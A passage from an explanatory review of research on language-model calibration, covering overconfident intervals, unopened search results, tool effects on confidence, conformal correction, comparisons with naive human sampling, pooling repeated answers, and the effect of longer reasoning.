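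Adding data had very different effects on the models' scores. In one dataset, Llama's score fell from 0.123 with the least data to 0.016 with the most, while GPT-5-nano's rose from 0.193 to 0.215. In the dataset with students' own deadlines, the average over all three models stayed at about 0.17. A model can use a deadline to tell a story about stress, but a deadline doesn't show that the student was stressed. Zhu and colleagues argue that the risk is greatest when data are rich enough to suggest a story but too weak to establish it.

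The models seldom ignored missing data. Most problems were causal claims the evidence didn't support and excessive certainty. Telling GPT-5-nano to stay within the evidence reduced its scores by about 60%. The models seem more likely to have answered despite gaps in the evidence than to have missed them, but the researchers examined only the explanations, not how the models produced them.

The researchers did not measure calibration, since nobody knew the true causes, and a guess about stress may have been right. The scoring is also somewhat subjective. When two of the researchers judged whether an explanation contained any problem, they agreed in 75% of 100 cases.

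### Search results that models don't open

A model with a search tool can search for more evidence, but it has to read what it finds. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) collects 225 facts that changed after the models' training data ended. For example, Enrique Lores became PayPal's chief executive on March 1, 2026. When asked in August whether Alex Chriss held the job, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed the outdated claim, citing PayPal's own website.

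In a controlled version of the test, Luna and six open-weight model configurations received the same ten results for each fact. Search raised their accuracy on claims like this by 27–42 points, but the share of searches in which a model opened no pages ranged from 3% to 76%. Luna opened none in 10% of these searches, compared with 54% when it used its usual search tool.

Answers based only on search snippets (the short extracts in a list of results) were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened and cited a page. For sports facts, the open models' rates were 20.2% and 2.1%. These comparisons exaggerate the benefit of opening pages if weaker models tend to open fewer of them. The model that skipped pages most often, Qwen3 8B, was also the least accurate.

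A further experiment tested whether the errors came from not reading the source or from something else. For 50 outdated sports claims, the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt. Gemma 4 31B had endorsed 14 of the claims when it had to find the page itself, and it had opened no page in any of those cases. With the page supplied, it endorsed none. For gpt-oss-20b, the number fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50.

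Qwen3 8B still endorsed 8 of 49 claims with the page in the prompt, down from 16, so reading wasn't its only problem. Walters and colleagues tracked its preference between two football clubs as it processed a prompt containing both an outdated claim and the player's current page. In failed cases, the model favored the new club at first but switched to the old one in the final layers, so it had taken in the new evidence but given it too little weight.

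To measure how much a model gains from evidence, researchers need to know what it can do without any. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, compares scores on the same questions with no evidence, with the relevant passages alone, and with the full documents or a retrieved selection. The share of the possible benefit that a model obtains is

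$$R=\frac{S_{\text{context}}-S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{passages}}-S_{\text{none}}}$$

Suppose two models both score 0.60 with the full documents and 0.70 with only the relevant passages, but without evidence one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50. With the full documents, the first gets 83% of the improvement it gets from the relevant passages alone, and the second gets 50%. The second model knows more but uses the text less effectively. The usual measure, accuracy with documents, would not show this difference.

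### Web search and code

Search may also make a model surer of its mistakes. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, when it answered without tools, when it used a tool because the prompt told it to, and when it used the tool after training. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a program that runs code for math problems. To keep the comparison fair, they measured confidence only on questions the model got wrong in all three set-ups.

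| Question set | Tool | Confidence in wrong answers: no tool / prompted / trained | Accuracy: no tool / prompted / trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% / 90% / 95% | 16% / 34% / 43% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% / 91% / 97% | 19% / 22% / 27% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 97% / 92% / 87% | 12% / 4% / 18% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 97% / 90% / 88% | 16% / 6% / 20% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% / 91% / 89% | 63% / 49% / 77% |

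Searching made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to noisy search results, which can seem to support a wrong answer, and to the definite feedback that running code gives. A crash, for example, clearly signals an error. The explanation is plausible, but all the search questions were factual and all the code questions were mathematical, so the type of question could account for part of the difference.

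The table doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that search makes calibration worse. On Natural Questions, the model without tools was about 72 points more confident than accurate, if its confidence in these errors was typical. The trained search agent was right 43% of the time, so its confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 57 points. The gap therefore probably shrank, because accuracy rose so much. On HotpotQA, the gap hardly changed. Search did clearly make the remaining errors harder to recognize.

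Training can improve this too. The reward that Damani and colleagues used, which combines correctness with the Brier score, gives zero to a right answer stated with 0% confidence and also to a wrong one. Xuan and colleagues wanted a right answer always to earn more than a wrong one. With equal weights on its two confidence terms, their reward for a stated confidence *q* is

$$\text{right: }1+\beta\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr]\qquad\text{wrong: }-\beta q^2$$

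A right answer earns a reward of at least 1, and a wrong one at most 0. The average reward is still highest when the model's stated confidence equals the probability that its answer is right. This kind of training reduced the calibration error of three small search agents by up to 68%, and their accuracy remained competitive.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes other agents that predicted their own scores on a task. They were overconfident on average but became better calibrated when given more information. The smallest model was more overconfident than the medium and large ones, which were about equally overconfident.

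### Learning from one's own failures

A prompt can also contain evidence about the model itself. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine contracts, one after another, to write short programs. For each one, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1, so accepting made sense only if the chance of success was above 50%. The earlier contracts stayed in the prompt, along with the model's attempts and their results.

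The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them. A model that accepted nearly every contract would fail about half the time, so if it had just predicted its success rate so far, its average prediction would have been about right. But after eight contracts, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero.

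The main exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, which became less overconfident and earned considerably more. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers. It had become more cautious in general without getting better at telling which tasks it could do, and its acceptance rate fell much more than its stated confidence.

More capable models weren't consistently less overconfident. In a separate test with 1,140 programming tasks, overconfidence declined from the weaker to the stronger Claude models, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. The models had to give their estimates without reasoning first, which may have disadvantaged some of them.

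Barkan and colleagues also had ten models fix bugs in real software, allowing up to 70 tool uses per task and asking for a new estimate after each use. The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the problem. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, even as they gathered evidence.

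## Whether models behave like naive samplers

Language models, like people, state ranges that are too narrow. The naive sampling model explains this in people as a result of small samples, but a language model could give equally narrow ranges for different reasons.

### Estimating powers of ten

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this called FermiEval. Its questions ask for rough estimates of things few people would know, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten, in this case 10¹³. The model gives two whole numbers, *L* and *U*, so that the range from 10^*L* to 10^*U* should contain the answer with a given probability, such as 90%. There are 500 test questions and another 500 for fitting corrections.

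The tests mainly used small commercial models of the period: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the right answer only about 65% of the time. Coverage stayed roughly flat as the requested confidence rose to 99.8%. Three open models were overconfident too.

For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers also built intervals from token probabilities. They asked the model for a single whole number and recorded the probabilities of the most likely candidates. They then selected candidates, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passed the target. The interval ran from the smallest selected number to the largest.

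| Requested confidence | Coverage of stated intervals | Coverage of intervals from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities therefore reflected more uncertainty than its stated intervals. The method exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the total usually overshoots the target and the range includes any unlisted numbers between the listed ones. At 90%, the wider intervals also scored worse than the stated ones on a measure that penalizes both width and misses.

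The answer key may also have lowered the models' scores. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), who reused the questions in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, say the key keeps only the exponent. An answer of 9,000 would then count as 10³, although 10⁴ is closer. Epstein and colleagues, however, describe the key as giving the best approximation.

### A correction that needs no new knowledge

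Epstein and colleagues repaired the intervals with conformal prediction, a statistical method that learns from past misses. It works as follows:

1. The model gives intervals for *n* questions with known answers.
2. Each interval gets a score for how far the true value *y* lies outside it, which is negative if the value lies inside:

$$s=\max(L-y,\;y-U)$$

3. The researcher sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a target coverage of 1 − *a*, the correction *q* is the score in position (1 − *a*)(*n* + 1), rounded up.
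4. Every new interval gets *q* added at both ends.

With nine past questions and a target of 80%, *q* is the eighth-lowest score. If that score is 3, every new interval grows by three powers of ten in each direction. A new question's score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions among the nine old scores, so it is no higher than the eighth-lowest 80% of the time. The same counting argument gives the coverage of a remembered sample's range.

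The method guarantees at least the target coverage, however bad the original intervals are, as long as the old and new questions are of the same kind. This guarantee holds on average across questions, not for each one. The method adds the same width to every interval, whether the model's estimate is well informed or a guess.

In FermiEval, the corrected intervals came very close to the requested coverage. They also improved the interval score, which adds an interval's width to a penalty for missing. At 99%, the penalty is 200 points for each power of ten by which the interval misses. The average score fell from 293 to 119, a 59% drop (the paper's abstract gives 54%).

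The correction gives the model only a record of how far its intervals tend to miss, much like the feedback weather forecasters get, and no information about pennies.

### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues suggest that the intervals are narrow because a model has a reasonable distribution over the possible answers but uses only a slice of it in any one reply. They call this the perception tunnel. The slice starts at a random point and holds a share *b* of the total probability, and the model treats it as the whole distribution.

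Suppose *b* is 60% and the slice runs from the 20th to the 80th percentile. For a 90% interval, the model cuts off 5% of the slice at each end, which is 3 percentage points of the full distribution. The interval then runs from the 23rd to the 77th percentile and covers 54%. In general, an interval with a nominal confidence of 1 − *a* leaves out a share *a*/2 of the slice at each end, so its coverage is

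$$b-2\cdot\frac{a}{2}\,b=b(1-a)$$

This assumes that the full distribution is calibrated. As the requested confidence approaches 100%, coverage levels off at *b*, so Epstein and colleagues use the plateau to estimate the size of the slice.

### Two explanations with the same curve

Naive sampling predicts a curve of the same shape. A "100%" interval based on *n* remembered values has a coverage of (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). If the population is evenly spread, an interval with nominal confidence *c* covers

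$$c\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

The perception tunnel gives *cb*, so the two formulas are identical when *b* = (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), or equivalently when *n* = (1 + *b*)/(1 − *b*). A plateau at 64% corresponds to an *n* of 4.6.

An estimated sample size of four or five isn't evidence that models retrieve that many cases, even though it is close to the number of items people are supposed to hold in mind. The formula converts any plateau in coverage into a sample size, whatever caused the plateau, so coverage curves can't show whether small samples caused it.

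Neither account fits GPT-4o-mini especially well. With a slice of 65%, both predict coverage of 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels, but measured coverage was 63%, 59% and 64%, with no steady rise. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the mismatch could be due to chance. A flat curve would also fit the reward view, if training had taught the model to give answers of similar width at every confidence level. Dorst and Mandelkern cite a similar result in people.

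Newer models respond to the requested confidence level. In *QuantSightBench*, where models forecast quantities in the news, GPT-5.4's intervals contained the true value 68% of the time when the prompt named no confidence level and 75% when it asked for 90%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share rose from 67% to 74%. Three other recent models widened their intervals as the target rose from 80% to 95%, but not by enough.

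Newer generations from the same developer tended to have better coverage. For 90% intervals, the best result was 79%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the worst was 62%, from DeepSeek v3.2. Under the formula, these would correspond to samples of about 15 and 5 items. But coverage also depended on the size of the answer. Most models covered more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10 and less than 65% of those above 100,000. A fixed sample size wouldn't explain this drop, because the counting argument is the same for large and small numbers. McKenzie and colleagues suspected that people have a similar difficulty with very large numbers.

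These forecasting questions differ from those in FermiEval, and nobody seems to have published FermiEval results for the leading models of late 2026.

### Where the comparison with human memory breaks down

A language model can attend to thousands of items in its context, so its sample is not limited by a human memory span. It could list forty Asian countries and use them all. When it answers without listing examples first, it may not retrieve separate cases at all. Training on a hundred countries updates the same weights each time, and the result may be closer to a summary of how populations vary than to a list of examples.

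*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) describes a way to predict the spread of a model's numerical answers from its internal activations, before the model generates a number. For two Llama models, the resulting 90% intervals contained 90–92% of the numbers the models generated. This result doesn't measure how often the models were right, but it shows that a model's activations can carry information about spread without the model first producing a series of examples.

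*BehaviorBench* (2026) compares two ways to have a model predict the distribution of people's behavior. The model can describe the whole distribution in one reply, or it can answer as one person at a time and researchers can tally the answers. Most general-purpose models were more accurate when they described the distribution. We would expect the reverse from a naive sampler, because its description would rest on a few cases while the tally would draw on many. Models' samples differ from their stated distributions often enough that *Sample What You Say* (2026) presents a way to train models to make the two match.

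A model can still base a particular answer on very little evidence, because it generates some of that evidence itself. Suppose it estimates the number of piano tuners in Chicago and writes that one household in twenty owns a piano. The rest of the calculation builds on that figure, but another attempt might start from one in a hundred. A single chain of assumptions like this is perhaps the closest thing in a model to a small sample. On average, a model is less uncertain after following one line of reasoning than it would be if it averaged over many, which Epstein and colleagues call the tunnel vision effect.

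Researchers need to vary the sample or the task to find out whether a model works from a small sample. If it does, its coverage should rise when it considers more items, it should evaluate intervals better than it produces them, and pooling its repeated answers should help.

### Considering more items

*PathFM* (2026) shows the effect in a system that actually samples, a forecasting model for numerical series rather than a language model. The model generates a set of possible futures and uses their spread to set an interval. Increasing the number of futures from 32 to 1,024 raised the coverage of its 80% intervals by 4 percentage points. The formula for naive sampling predicts a rise of 4.7 points, from 75.2% to 79.8%.

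More samples don't remove the other errors. With 512 futures, the 90% intervals covered 86.5% of the outcomes. The formula accounts for less than half a point of that 3.5-point shortfall, so most of it must come from the forecasts themselves.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied how many cases a language model recalls and then measured the coverage of its intervals. The closest results come from giving models more evidence. In *QuantSightBench*, background information generally improved coverage, and letting models search a news archive improved it further, especially for the weaker open models. But the extra text added new facts as well as more items, so the improvement could come from knowing more about the particular question. When models searched, coverage was about 86% on questions that took one round and 65% on those that took five. *QuantSightBench* attributes this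 drop to harder questions taking more rounds.

A model can also give several estimates within one reply. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked for five probabilities, each with a weight, and averaged them. In one question, the model estimated how likely it was that a man described as a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Its direct estimate was 2%. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5% and averaged 1.9%, so they added little to the original judgment.

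Jhang ran 45 preplanned tests on models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Eleven confirmed the predicted direction, and only one effect, an increase in error, exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set as meaningful. In a later experiment, asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 points. These results concern single probabilities, not intervals, and five estimates written one after another are far from independent.

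### Producing and evaluating intervals

In a version of Hansson and colleagues' experiment for language models, one copy of a model would produce intervals and another copy, in a fresh conversation, would judge how likely each interval is to contain the true value. No 2025–2026 study seems to have done this.

Renda and colleagues came closest to testing this when they varied how models express a prior. GPT-4o and o4-mini gave either the parameters of a distribution, such as its mean and standard deviation, or five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. The format did not meaningfully affect performance. But both formats require a model to produce a spread, so the comparison doesn't test how models evaluate one they are given.

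The difference between GPT-4o-mini's stated intervals and its token probabilities looks a bit like the gap between production and evaluation in people. The model generated the limits of a range in the first case and assigned probabilities to individual values in the second. But Epstein and colleagues never asked it to evaluate a range, and the two methods used different prompts. Even a clear gap wouldn't prove that the model was sampling, because the reward view also predicts one.

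### Pooling repeated answers

If each reply reflects a different part of the distribution, many replies together should recover the tails that single replies miss. Epstein and colleagues prove that this works under their hypothesis. The model is asked for a 90% interval many times, and the corrected interval runs from the 5th percentile of the lower limits to the 95th percentile of the upper limits.

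With a slice of 60%, the lower limits are spread evenly between the 3rd and the 43rd percentile of the full distribution. The value 5% of the way up that range is the 5th percentile, which is the correct lower limit for a 90% interval. The method works for a slice of any size.

Pooling intervals would help a naive sampler nearly as much. If someone draws four fresh items each time from an evenly spread population, each 90% interval covers 54% on average, and the pooled interval would cover about 92%. A test of pooling would therefore support both accounts if it succeeded and count against both if it failed. The FermiEval paper reports no such test, and no later study seems to have run one.

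Fortuna and Bertalanič tested pooling best guesses by collecting 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi questions from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Averaging 30 answers from the same model on a logarithmic scale reduced its error by a median of 1.7% and at most 5.4%. On the FermiEval questions, the median reduction was 1.0%.

Pooling achieved so little because a model tends to make the same mistake each time. Of the variance in a model's errors, a median of 91% was common to all its answers to a given question. If that share is *ρ*, a group of *N* answers is worth only

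$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With *ρ* at 0.906, thirty answers are worth 1.1.

This doesn't rule out naive sampling, because naive samplers share much of their error too. Suppose someone repeatedly estimates Burma's population as the average of four randomly recalled Asian countries. Part of the error is the difference between Burma and the Asian average, which is the same every time, and the rest varies with the four countries recalled. With random samples of *n* items, the shared part makes up *n*/(*n* + 1) of the variance, or 80% for four items. A share of 91% would correspond to about ten items, but as with coverage, the formula would give a number of items whatever caused the shared error.

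Pooling best guesses is therefore a weak test, and pooling intervals would be a sharper one. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that pooling intervals would work. In four of the models, the middle half of the answers to a typical question spanned only 0.10 powers of ten. Making the output more random widened this to 0.44 but changed the error of a group of ten by at most about 1%. Across all 15 models, the median error of a single answer was 1.86 powers of ten. If the limits of a model's intervals vary as little as its best guesses do, pooling the intervals won't recover the missing tails.

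Letting copies of a model discuss their answers made agreement a worse guide to accuracy. Groups of five copies saw each other's answers and revised their own over two rounds. Their disagreement fell by 93%, but their pooled answer was only 2.1% more accurate than one copy's original answer. Anyone who used agreement as a measure of confidence would have become much more confident with almost no gain in accuracy.

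The models in these experiments were fairly small and did no extended reasoning, but *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in leading models that forecast world events. Forecasts from the same or similar models were highly correlated, and the best groups combined accurate models that made different errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with groups made up of a single model, though the mixture was no better than the best of the five.

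Repeated answers are more useful for identifying wrong answers. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks and measured AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Subject | Stated confidence, one attempt | Stated confidence, eight attempts | Stated confidence and agreement, two attempts |
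|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Science and engineering | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Humanities | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Averaging stated confidence over eight attempts helped, but combining stated confidence with agreement between just two attempts helped more. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that asking repeatedly gives a more stable signal than asking once. Del and colleagues chose not to measure calibration, so their result doesn't show whether the confidence figures were too high.

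### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning could let a model draw on more cases when it makes a judgment, which should widen its intervals if small samples are the problem. It could also commit the model more firmly to one line of thought.

*QuantSightBench* tested whether more reasoning improves the coverage of models' 90% intervals. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, coverage rose from 65% to 73% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 70% to 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 63% to 65% for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell from 77% to 76% for GPT-5.1. With 1,000 questions, differences of two or three points could be chance, so only the gain for Opus is clear. Renda and colleagues varied o4-mini's reasoning effort and found no consequential effect. Hobor and colleagues conclude from their own test of intervals that larger models do better but extra reasoning doesn't always help.

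Studies of single answers disagree more sharply. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable non-reasoning models in 33 of 36 settings. The advantage held even on factual questions, where both were about equally accurate, so it didn't come simply from knowing more answers.

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Longer reasoning made the models more overconfident. The models were 49% accurate with reasoning alone and 89% accurate when they could search for evidence.

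*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looks at questions that models got wrong at every reasoning setting. More reasoning made the models surer of their wrong answers. From the lowest to the highest setting, calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. But any gain in confidence on these questions counts as worse calibration, even if a model's confidence in its right answers to other questions rises by more.

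These findings may be compatible, because the favorable study compares models with different training, while the other two vary how long a given model reasons. Learning to check alternatives could improve calibration even if reasoning past a certain length doesn't. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), calibration worsened modestly in small models once their reasoning passed 10,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, stayed better calibrated, probably because its confidence dropped when its reasoning ran long.

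All these studies are limited as tests of the sampling view because they measure the length of the reasoning, not how many separate cases it covers, and a model can write 10,000 tokens about a single set of assumptions.
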